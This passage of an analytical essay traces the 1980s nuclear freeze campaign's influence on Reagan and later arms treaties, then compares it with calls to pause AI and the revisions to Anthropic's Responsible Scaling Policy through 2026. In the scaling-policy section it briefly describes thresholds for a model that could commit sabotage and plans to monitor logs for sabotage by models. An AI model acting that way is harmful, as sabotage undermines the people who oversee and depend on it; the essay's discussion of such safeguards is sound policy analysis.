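The administration adopted the build-down before the Senate could vote on it. By the end of October 1983, a much more detailed version was part of the American position in START, so senators could no longer vote for it as an alternative to Reagan's policy. After the freeze amendment failed, its sponsors offered the build-down as a second amendment, partly to give senators who had just opposed the freeze something to support. The Senate voted 84 to 13 not to table it, but only on the condition that the sponsors would then withdraw it. Many of the 84 may have voted that way to end the argument, so the vote is poor evidence of support for the plan itself. The Christian Science Monitor's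 *News In Brief* (1983) nevertheless reported that the Senate had signalled its support.

### Whether Congress absorbed the movement

These two years can be read as the story of a radical demand that politicians and moderate specialists took over and made harmless. The freeze proposal first called on the governments to adopt a freeze, then to decide when and how to have one, and then to pursue the objective of negotiating one. Jackson and Warner used the word "freeze" for a plan that would let building continue, and the build-down let moderates support both reductions and the MX. *Fifth Estate* had expected something like this.

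Kennedy and Hatfield made the text vague before the campaign's opponents did. They wrote "when and how" into the resolution at the start, and Forsberg endorsed it. The resolution allowed for Warnke's version of the freeze as well as her own, which suited her aim of winning broad support, even if it gave members of Congress more leeway than she would have liked.

The sponsors could also say that nothing stronger would have passed. The House had rejected their order of events by two votes in 1982, and most senators would not accept even "when and how" in 1983. This is a convincing defence of the Kennedy-Hatfield wording, but a less convincing one of the May 1983 amendments. The resolution passed by a margin of 129 votes, so the sponsors could have lost more than 60 supporters and still won. They might have done better with a smaller majority for a clearer text. However, a narrow House vote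 would not have impressed the Senate, and the sponsors did not fully control the text, since they had lost the floor vote on the Levitas amendment.

### Cutting off the money

In December 1983, the campaign's fourth national conference adopted a clearer demand and decided to make more use of Congress's power over spending. Campaigners would press Congress to suspend funding for nuclear tests, for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, and for anti-satellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union halted the same activities. Negotiations on a comprehensive freeze would follow immediately.

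This was a partial freeze, similar to those many specialists had recommended and to the Union of Concerned Scientists' 1977 proposal. The campaign had left warhead production, the hardest part to verify, for the later negotiations. The new demand was therefore narrower than the Call and in some ways easier to carry out, but it would have had the force of law.

The administration asked for $23.1 billion for strategic forces in fiscal year 1983, and the Congressional Research Service calculated that a comprehensive freeze would affect at least $14.47 billion of it.

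A member could no longer support the campaign's resolution and also vote for the MX. The National Academies survey concludes that this change reduced the number of freeze supporters in Congress. That supports the sponsors' claim that a stronger measure would have had fewer votes, and it suggests that some of the 278 had supported the freeze only while it did not affect a weapon. By the spring of 1984, the freeze was one of several arms control proposals before Congress and no longer clearly the leading one.

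The freeze did better in the Democratic Party, which had endorsed it in 1982. The party's 1984 platform committed a Democratic president to start temporary, mutual moratoria on Inauguration Day, 20 January 1985. These would cover underground nuclear tests, anti-satellite and space weapons, new strategic ballistic missiles and nuclear-armed cruise missiles at sea, and were to "lead promptly" to negotiations on a comprehensive freeze. Walter Mondale, the party's candidate and a long-standing supporter of the freeze, promised to carry this out.

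On 5 October 1984, Kennedy again offered his amendment to a bill to raise the debt limit. The Senate tabled it by 55 votes to 42, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*, so the freeze had gained two votes in almost a year. A month later Reagan, who had no intention of negotiating a freeze, won re-election. Millions of people who told pollsters they wanted one must have voted for him, as some freeze supporters in western Massachusetts had in 1980.

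## The campaign shrinks, treaties follow, and historians dispute the credit, 1985–1992

After the 1984 election the freeze campaign had no obvious way forward. Its original plan ran only to that year, its candidate had lost 49 states, and Reagan had four more years in office. By the end of 1987 the campaign no longer existed as a separate organisation, and Reagan had signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. Historians and veterans of the movement still argue about whether the campaign helped bring about the treaty.

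### Losing the public's attention

In *Freeze!*, a history of the campaign, Maar (2022) claims that Reagan's victory did the campaign "irreparable damage". David Cortright, who led SANE at the time and later became a scholar of peace movements, disputes this in *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024). He writes that the Freeze Campaign itself faltered after 1984, but the wider disarmament movement kept growing. SANE and the Council for a Livable World, an arms control lobby, reached their highest membership around 1986. Both accounts can be right, since Maar is describing one organisation and Cortright a network of them.

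The press had begun to lose interest before the election. Wittner says coverage fell rapidly after 1983. The campaign had made news with crowds, ballot measures and close votes in Congress, and by then it had few new ones.

Reagan had also given reporters another subject. On 23 March 1983, a week after the House opened its debate on the freeze, he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against missiles. He asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which sounded much like what the protesters wanted. Santese (2023) writes in *The SDI* that the campaign found the programme hard to fight. Its leaders thought a research project was too abstract to bring people onto the streets, so they warned about it in their fact sheets but organised no public events against it. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984, and afterwards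 asked about SDI instead.

Maar argued in his earlier paper that SDI allowed the White House to steal the campaign's momentum. The polls support only part of this. Support for a freeze hardly changed between 1982 and 1983, so Reagan's speech announcing SDI did not turn many people against the idea. More plausibly, it made the freeze seem less urgent, because people who feared nuclear war could now believe the president was doing something about it. Maar also argued that the campaign was "the victim of its own successes", because politicians used the freeze's popularity to win elections while watering down the resolution.

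Activists turned to narrower targets. Lobbyists from the peace groups met every Monday in Washington and passed requests to supporters in lawmakers' home districts. In 1986 the House voted to curb nuclear and anti-satellite tests and to cut SDI funding. A Congressional Quarterly reporter called the votes an arms control "grand slam", although some measures never became law. In 1987 the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE to form SANE/Freeze, which became Peace Action in the 1990s.

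### What the governments did instead

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a comprehensive freeze. They reduced their arsenals without one, and each stopped testing separately.

| Step | What it did | Compared with the Call |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium, August 1985 to February 1987 | The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests while the United States continued | One of three activities, on one side |
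| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Both sides gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and could not test or build more | A complete halt for one class of missile, with abolition instead of a freeze |
| START I, July 1991 | Limited each side to 1,600 launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads | Reductions without a halt; modernisation could continue |
| American test moratorium law, October 1992 | Stopped American tests for nine months and called for an end to testing after 1996 | Testing only, under one country's law |

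Forsberg had warned that governments making cuts without a freeze would go on deploying more dangerous weapons, and to some extent they did. The Air Force put 50 MX missiles into silos in the late 1980s, and the Navy began deploying the Trident II in 1990, a year before START I. But the treaty halved the Soviet force of heavy ten-warhead missiles, from 308 to 154. These missiles most threatened American silos, and a freeze alone would have left them all in place.

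The treaties count against claims on both sides of the earlier debate. Warnke had told the Federation of American Scientists that the two governments would have to stop adding weapons before they could reduce them, which turned out to be wrong. Anyone who thought Moscow would never give up its advantage in heavy missiles was also wrong.

Wittner goes too far when he writes that by the early 1990s the two countries had "ceased the testing, development, and deployment of nuclear weapons". Testing had stopped by the end of 1992, but the United States was still deploying the Trident II. American production of new warheads had also stopped, which was one of the Call's main demands, but arms control had little to do with it. Production stopped largely because the government had halted work at the Rocky Flats plant in 1989 over safety and contamination.

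Cortright restated the case for the movement in a December 2025 article for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, writing that the negotiations led to a treaty "reducing weapons levels by about 80 percent". START I alone required a cut of only about two-fifths, from a little over 10,000 strategic warheads on each side, under the treaty's counting rules, to a ceiling of 6,000. The 80 percent figure makes sense only for the decline in the arsenals over several decades and several agreements.

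### From the freeze to the end of American testing

The 1992 law has the best-documented connection to the campaign. After the House passed its freeze resolution in 1983, some activists wanted a "quick freeze" that would begin by halting nuclear tests. They assumed that a government unable to test would find it hard to develop new weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985, gave them an opportunity that August when he stopped Soviet tests on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima and invited the United States to do the same.

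In three months, SANE and the Freeze Campaign collected more than a million signatures for a joint moratorium on nuclear testing and delivered them to Gorbachev at his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva. Reagan did not join, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. In August 1986 the House had voted 234 to 155 for Markey's proposal to cut off funds for tests above one kiloton, but a parallel bill from Hatfield and Kennedy failed in the Senate. The House passed similar measures in 1987 and 1988 with the same result. Police made more than 13,000 arrests at protests at the Nevada test site between 1985 and 1988. Those arrested included Cortright and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

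Organisers at Oregon Peaceworks, a state group within the Freeze Campaign, persuaded Mike Kopetski, a local legislator, to run for Congress and took him to the test site. He lost narrowly in 1988, won in 1990, and introduced a one-year testing moratorium in 1991. Hatfield led the effort in the Senate, where sponsors won over hesitant colleagues by shortening the moratorium to nine months. The Senate passed it 68 to 26. The sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, President George H. W. Bush's home state. Bush opposed the moratorium but signed the bill on 2 October 1992.

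The activists recruited the sponsor and kept promoting the proposal for years after the press had lost interest. But the Senate had refused to pass similar bills when the movement was larger, and it agreed only after the Soviet Union had broken up and Moscow had again stopped testing. The end of the Cold War probably influenced the senators who changed sides more than the activists did, though without the activists those senators might not have had a bill ready to vote for.

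### Language, talks and budgets

Wittner and Cortright both credit public pressure with much of what happened in the 1980s. Wittner argues that the movement and Gorbachev together "boxed in" Reagan and Bush. Cortright emphasises that Reagan's approach softened before Gorbachev came to power, so Gorbachev cannot have caused the change.

If the historians who credit the movement are right, Reagan's officials should have worried about it in private, and in memos from 1982 they did treat it as a serious threat. David Gergen later recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's plans for defence. Reagan should also have made concessions while the movement was strong, and the change in his language fits this well. In April 1982, five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won.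 He repeated this in his State of the Union address in 1984, an election year. That autumn he received the Soviet foreign minister and, at the United Nations, called for better relations with Moscow. Randy Kehler, the campaign's coordinator, said that the man elected in 1984 "was quite different from the Ronald Reagan of 1980".

The movement also has a good claim to have brought forward the strategic arms talks. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) credits it with helping to start them, and Santese found support for this in the Reagan Library. Reagan had meant to build up American forces before negotiating, but he announced his START proposal in a speech at Eureka College in May 1982, when the build-up was far from complete. Santese concludes that he was "in some ways forced" to do so. Polls showed that nearly half the public thought he had not done enough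 to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

But the freeze campaign cannot take all the credit. Santese names Congress and the NATO governments as two other audiences for the speech, and those governments were responding mainly to protests in their own countries. The administration could also open talks without offering terms Moscow was likely to accept. The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis, quoted in Maar's early paper, writes that most observers saw Reagan's first proposals as efforts to "stalemate arms control".

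The campaign affected weapons budgets, but less than Cortright suggests. He credits the campaign against the MX with helping to cut the planned force from 200 missiles to 50. Reagan had already reduced the number to 100 in October 1981, when he dropped Carter's plan to move the missiles around the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Ranchers, Native American communities and the Mormon Church had fought that plan before most of the country had heard of the freeze. Congress made the second cut, from 100 to 50, in 1985. By then SANE, Common Cause and other groups could get hundreds or thousands of voters to contact a particular member at short notice. But many members also doubted the value of a missile in a vulnerable silo, so it is hard to say how much of the second cut was due to lobbying.

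The fight over the MX also affected the arms negotiations. Several moderates, including Representative Al Gore and Senator William Cohen, offered to support the missile if Reagan negotiated more seriously. Disarmament groups rejected the bargain, but by late 1983 the administration had accepted some of the moderates' proposals. The missile survived and the American position became more flexible, but Cortright himself says the talks remained largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power.

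### Whose terms were in the INF Treaty?

Stephanie Freeman, a historian at the State Department, argues in *Dreams for a Decade*, her study of the movements to abolish nuclear weapons, that activists influenced the content of the treaties. The case for public pressure would seem weakest there, since neither treaty froze arsenals before cutting them. In Freeman's account, activists hurried Reagan into talks, shifted the discussion from limiting weapons to reducing them, and influenced Gorbachev's decision to seek a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

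Griffith (2025), in a review of *Dreams for a Decade*, praises the book's research but thinks it exaggerates. He points out that Reagan rejected the freeze campaign's goals and its strategy. From 1981 his administration held to the "zero option", under which both sides would give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. It then put hundreds of new missiles into Western Europe and traded them away for the Soviet ones. Griffith adds that American officials also wanted the treaty for military reasons, because the Soviet missiles threatened Western bases across Europe and Asia.

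Griffith is convincing on the American campaign. A freeze signed in 1982 would have blocked the NATO missiles and left the Soviet SS-20s in place, so the INF Treaty was close to the opposite of what the campaign had asked for. Freeman's point about reductions is also doubtful, since Carter sought deep cuts in 1977, before there was a freeze campaign.

The European protesters have a stronger claim to credit for the treaty. Many of their placards read "no to Cruise and Pershing, no to SS-20", which is roughly what the treaty did. Reagan announced the zero option, which closely resembled their demand, in November 1981 with the protests in mind. According to Santese, Reagan's administration knew that Moscow would find it unacceptable and wanted to make the Soviet side look unwilling to compromise. A new Soviet leader accepted it six years later.

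The protesters had trouble seeing the treaty as a victory. Cortright describes a 1987 German Green Party conference on the treaty, where he found the participants glum. They had failed to keep the missiles out in 1983 and thought they had lost. He told them to celebrate the treaty and claim it as their own.

### The build-up

Griffith gives some credit to the American build-up because the new missiles in Europe gave Reagan something to trade. But Soviet concessions did not follow the deployments fairly soon, as they should have if military pressure had been the main cause. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first missiles arrived. They agreed to return in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took office, which suggests that the walkout had not worked. But Moscow did not accept the zero option until 1987.

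The missiles probably affected the terms. Even Gorbachev probably would not have scrapped the SS-20s in return for nothing, and here weapons already built were worth more in a negotiation than Warnke's rule would suggest. But the build-up does not explain the timing of the bargain.

In a broader version of the argument, the cost of keeping up with the United States, and with SDI in particular, forced Moscow to settle. Frances FitzGerald, who wrote a history of SDI that Santese draws on, rejects the idea that Reagan's officials designed the programme to bankrupt the Soviet Union. She thinks Reagan announced it largely because of domestic politics, with votes on the freeze and the MX approaching. His motives do not show what effect SDI had on Moscow. SDI was also an obstacle to agreement, because Gorbachev at first refused to make a deal on intermediate-range missiles unless Reagan accepted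 limits on the programme. He dropped that condition only in February 1987.

### Reagan's own beliefs and the scares of 1983

Other writers give the credit to Reagan himself. Maar names Paul Lettow, who describes Reagan's quest to abolish nuclear weapons, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, who describe his secret war against those weapons. If they are right, there should be evidence that Reagan talked about abolition in private, against his advisers' wishes and when he had little to gain.

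In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains ...", he might go to see Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, and "propose eliminating all nuclear weapons". Shultz recalls the conversation in his memoirs, which Wittner quotes. Shultz was startled, and by Wittner's account he and other officials were horrified.

Wittner uses the remark as evidence of public pressure, and its first half supports him, since Reagan was talking about arms control as a political issue. But few voters were asking Reagan to abolish nuclear weapons, and he had easier ways to calm them if that was all he wanted. Domestic pressure also cannot easily explain why he discussed abolition with Gorbachev at their summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986, when the freeze was no longer a major campaign issue.

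Reagan's beliefs also don't explain the timing. He had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated, and he spent his first years in office building new weapons. If he had hated nuclear weapons all along, something else must have changed for that hatred to lead to agreements.

One possible explanation is the fear of war in late 1983. In November NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials seem to have worried that it was cover for a real attack. Reagan had recently seen an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war set in Lawrence, Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective" and left him "greatly depressed". Nearly 100 million people watched the broadcast on 20 November.

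If these events changed Reagan's mind, the turning point should have come around the end of 1983. His public tone became noticeably warmer in January 1984. But he had already softened his language and made his START proposal in the spring of 1982, so the scare cannot have caused either. The later change is hard to attribute because 1984 was an election year, when public pressure would have pushed him the same way. His staff treated the film as a public relations problem. They listed 26 ways to respond to it, and Gergen advised presenting Reagan's existing policies as the way to prevent such a war.

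### Gorbachev

The talks were stuck before 1985 and moved afterwards under the same American president, as one would expect if Gorbachev made the difference. He accepted the zero option, inspectors at a Soviet missile plant, and cuts in the heavy missiles that his predecessors had protected. None of the other proposed explanations fits the timing and content of the treaties as well.

Defenders of the movement reply that it had influenced Gorbachev. Wittner calls him a "movement convert" and points to his frequent meetings with Western peace activists. He also quotes Gorbachev telling The Washington Post in May 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists, ecologists and antiwar organisations. Gorbachev said this a week before Reagan arrived in Moscow for a summit, when he had good reason to be polite about Western public opinion. The test moratorium is better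 evidence, because stopping Soviet tests for a year and a half while the Americans continued was a military sacrifice. Still, a test ban was a much older demand than the freeze, and Gorbachev also badly wanted to spend less on weapons.

Even if Wittner is right about Gorbachev, the American freeze campaign would deserve only part of the credit. Gorbachev's list covers many groups in many countries, some of which had different goals. David Meyer, another scholar of the movement, wrote in 2024 that antinuclear campaigns had worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while". Meyer believes they encouraged caution and made the arms race a little less threatening, though activists usually wanted far more than they got.

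### Putting a number on the influence

In an essay on whether protest could restrain AI development, Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to estimate the freeze campaign's influence. He judged that protest raised the chance of Reagan's shift by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15. He defines influence as

$$P(\text{event with protests}) - P(\text{event without protests})$$

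If Reagan's chance of changing course without protests was 30 per cent, Harrison's estimate would mean that the protests raised it to between 50 and 70 per cent. He does not say what he thinks the starting figure was, and nobody can observe it because the protests did happen.

The ranges Harrison calls confidence intervals are judgements he made after reading about each historical case for two to four hours, not calculations from data. He says that he is unsure of his reading of the history and that he has taken part in AI protests. He also describes the outcome loosely, referring to Reagan's "move towards a 'nuclear freeze'" although Reagan opposed a freeze throughout his presidency. He writes that Reagan went from calling the protesters dupes of Moscow to telling them "I'm with you", but Reagan said "I'm with you" about six months before he called them dupes.

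The two estimates do imply something about the treaties. Suppose that protest could affect them only by changing Reagan's approach, and take the middle of each range. Then

$$0.10 = 0.30 \times x, \quad \text{so} \quad x \approx 0.33$$

where *x* is how much Reagan's shift raised the chance of the treaties. On these figures, his change of approach made the treaties about 33 percentage points more likely. If some of the protesters' influence went through Gorbachev instead, Reagan's shift mattered even less than that.

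It is reasonable to give protest more credit for Reagan's shift than for the treaties, because the evidence that it influenced his language and the opening of talks is much stronger. But the historical record does not show whether 20 to 40 points is a better estimate than 10 to 20 or 50 to 60.

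## Calls to pause AI and the companies' scaling policies, 2023–2026

When Harrison made his estimate, the idea of an AI pause was only months old. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time, about a week earlier. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders could audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. The leading companies did not pause their work in response to the letter.

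That September Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. "Scaling" means training AI models with more computing power and data, which generally makes them more capable. A scaling policy is a company's own rule about which safeguards it must have in place, at stated levels of capability, before it develops a model further or releases it.

ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities, was advising developers on such policies. According to *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, a policy should specify how capable a model the developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when the developer would have to stop deploying or scaling until those protections improved. Anthropic accepted that its own rules might require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in a passage quoted in PC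 Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The letter's signatories wanted every laboratory to pause immediately, while Anthropic promised to pause alone if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

### The exchange of October 2023

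Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* that people who wanted a pause should support scaling policies. He welcomed their campaign because it built public support for regulation, but he thought it lacked a coherent policy. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to write that condition into their scaling policies. This was a fair criticism of the March letter, which gave a minimum length for the pause but no test for when to end it. His argument is less persuasive to someone who doubts that anybody knows how to write such a test.

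Siméon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, reversed Hubinger's title in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He called the policies a nice attempt at committing to specific practices, but thought they omitted basic parts of risk management and let companies oversell and underdeliver. He suggested that "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name if a developer could not rule out a 1 per cent risk of extinction. He wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and state plainly what they did not cover.

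Other critics also disliked the name, because it implied that companies could scale responsibly. The two camps disagreed most sharply about the burden of proof. These critics wanted a developer to show that its next model would be safe before training it. Under a scaling policy, training normally continues until the evidence points to danger, so a company could miss a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

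Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea of scaling policies, defended them in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that even the early ones reduced risk, because they made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if a company could not prepare those measures in time. But he did not claim that voluntary policies were enough, or consider them a substitute for regulation.

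Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted. He would have paused AI development worldwide if the decision had been his, but he was less sure about a pause that only some developers would observe. He supported scaling policies as a compromise with people who were less worried than he was.

### How a scaling policy works

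Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four capability thresholds:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- The model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
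- People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems, so it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- The model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

For the research threshold, Anthropic looks at its own AI research. It will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also do so if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. "Double" here means two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. Two such years give

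$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

so progress would have to be 81-fold in a single year, rather than 18-fold.

Anthropic then has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff test the models, and since February 2026 the company has promised a public Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe the models' abilities and the company's protections, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a model above the research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review.

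Anthropic's policy sets safeguards for each threshold. For the first, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. It also pays outsiders to find ways around them and guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. For the research threshold, it plans to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage by employees or models. The policy also recommends that every developer have stronger protections by then, including security that could stop very capable attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to have them itself.

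The last part is the condition for stopping. In the current policy it applies to models above the research threshold and depends on Anthropic's rivals.

| Rivals' position | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
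| A rival is close behind or ahead, and its protections are weak | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

The third row describes the situation that people who fear an AI race worry about most. The first two rows do not cover cases in which Anthropic cannot tell how far ahead its rivals are.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions did not depend on rivals in this way. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless measures are in place to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes a commitment to pause.

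On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong protections, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

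Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement, including that one company might be unable to reach the old policy's highest safety levels. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. It also said that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

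The collective action argument is sound but incomplete. If a careless rival is about to build the same model, one company's pause may change who builds it first without preventing the danger. But the argument holds only if a pause would not influence anyone else. Anthropic had hoped from the beginning that its policy would start a "race to the top", and it says that other companies did copy its safeguards. A leading company's pause might have had a similar effect. Every other developer can also use the same argument to justify carrying on.

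An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

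An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible scaling policy v3*, pointing out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to stop, and held the company responsible for that impression. A critic replied on LessWrong, a discussion site for AI safety and related subjects, that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

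Both could be right about what happened. The policy's text included an exception that allowed the company to drop its commitment, but some of its employees talked as if there were no exception. For someone deciding in 2023 whether to campaign for a law or trust a voluntary policy, the employees' assurances probably mattered more than the exception.

### Who changes the rules

Pause advocates had objected from the start that companies write their own scaling policies and can rewrite them. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter. In 2024 the company added a threshold for automated AI research, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers.

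Other changes loosened Anthropic's policy. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it had built models at the current one. In May, the same month it activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, it widened an exception for employees who might steal a model. It said that few employees could do so and that the main danger came from many outsiders getting around the model's restrictions.

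In May 2026, the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons became stricter in one way and looser in another. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced expert team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a scarce specialist. A model that helped such a team a great deal without replacing the specialist might have crossed only the old threshold.

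In July Anthropic also clarified that a constant rate of AI progress would not cross the research threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. The company reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This definition of acceleration is reasonable, but under it a company's models could do a very large share of its research without triggering the strictest safeguards.

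Anthropic published these changes and its reasons for them, which let outsiders criticise the changes but not stop them. A company under commercial pressure is poorly placed to judge whether its own rule has become too strict.

### Whether the policies did what their supporters claimed

Supporters argued that scaling policies could restrain companies before any law did. The best evidence is Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons. To meet its ASL-3 standard, the company developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous content and activated the safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says it did this faster because of the policy. That is its own account, but the safeguards exist, and some other developers have introduced similar ones.

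Anthropic also says it could meet this standard at a reasonable cost. It withdrew the broader pledge before meeting the higher levels, which it expected to be much harder. Its experience therefore strongly suggests that a voluntary policy can produce affordable safeguards, but gives little reason to think that one will stop a company when stopping is expensive.

Supporters also hoped that a threshold would turn evidence of danger into a reason for everyone to act. By Anthropic's own account, this mostly failed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the models were safe. But passing those tests did not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, developers have also released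 more powerful models.

Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway in these uncertain cases, as a precaution. But a company can act on its own doubts more easily than it can persuade a rival or a government to share them, which strengthens the critics' case about the burden of proof. An ambiguous result lets developers continue if someone else has to prove danger, but would stop them if they had to prove safety before training. The stricter rule could stop a harmless model for years, because the science of testing cannot yet settle whether such a model is safe.

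Critics also feared that voluntary policies would make regulation look unnecessary. So far, the policies have been a model for some laws. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's codes of practice, which require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These requirements go further than voluntary promises, but requiring a company to have a policy is much weaker than telling it when to stop. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that safety had gained little traction with the federal government.

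### What a pause would stop, and until when

Hubinger's complaint that pause advocates had no concrete policy became less accurate over the next three years. The main proposals differ mostly in what they would stop and how the pause would end.

| Proposal | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months |
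| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of AI that greatly exceeds human abilities | Broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| PauseAI | Development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually by treaty | People know how to keep superintelligent systems safe and under control |
| WeMove Europe petition, August 2026 | Development of dangerous AI systems | Companies can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe |

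The Future of Life Institute also organised the 2025 statement, whose signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. They asked for a prohibition that would be lifted once certain conditions were met, whereas the 2023 signatories had asked for a pause of a specified length. The fourth proposal comes from WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), which also asks the EU to work towards an international pause until governments have drafted a global treaty.

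In a workshop paper (Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), Lennart Finke examined how such an agreement might end. He assumed that the NATO members and China would sign it and cap the computing power a developer could use to train a model. The cap would not stop progress completely, since developers could still improve their data and algorithms. Governments could then raise the cap in stages.

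Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with a provision for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A fixed term would be easy to check, but developers who expected the limit to lapse would spend the term preparing to build, much as Garwin had warned about a nuclear freeze with a deadline. Keeping the limit until experts agreed that AI was safe would fit its purpose better, though governments might not want to leave that decision to a council of experts.

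He recommended a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. He also proposed that a country should give four months' notice before withdrawing, because a company had built a large data centre in about four months and a country outside the agreement might catch up that quickly. Finke assumed that American models were about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a lead that short, a government would want to be able to leave quickly, but a short notice period does little to reassure the other countries.

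Defenders of scaling policies also argued that a general halt lacked political support. Finke notes that surveys suggest many people in the United States and Britain would favour limits on AI development, but few have campaigned for them. Da Rui and Fournes, two members of PauseAI, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group had spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries. They recount that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

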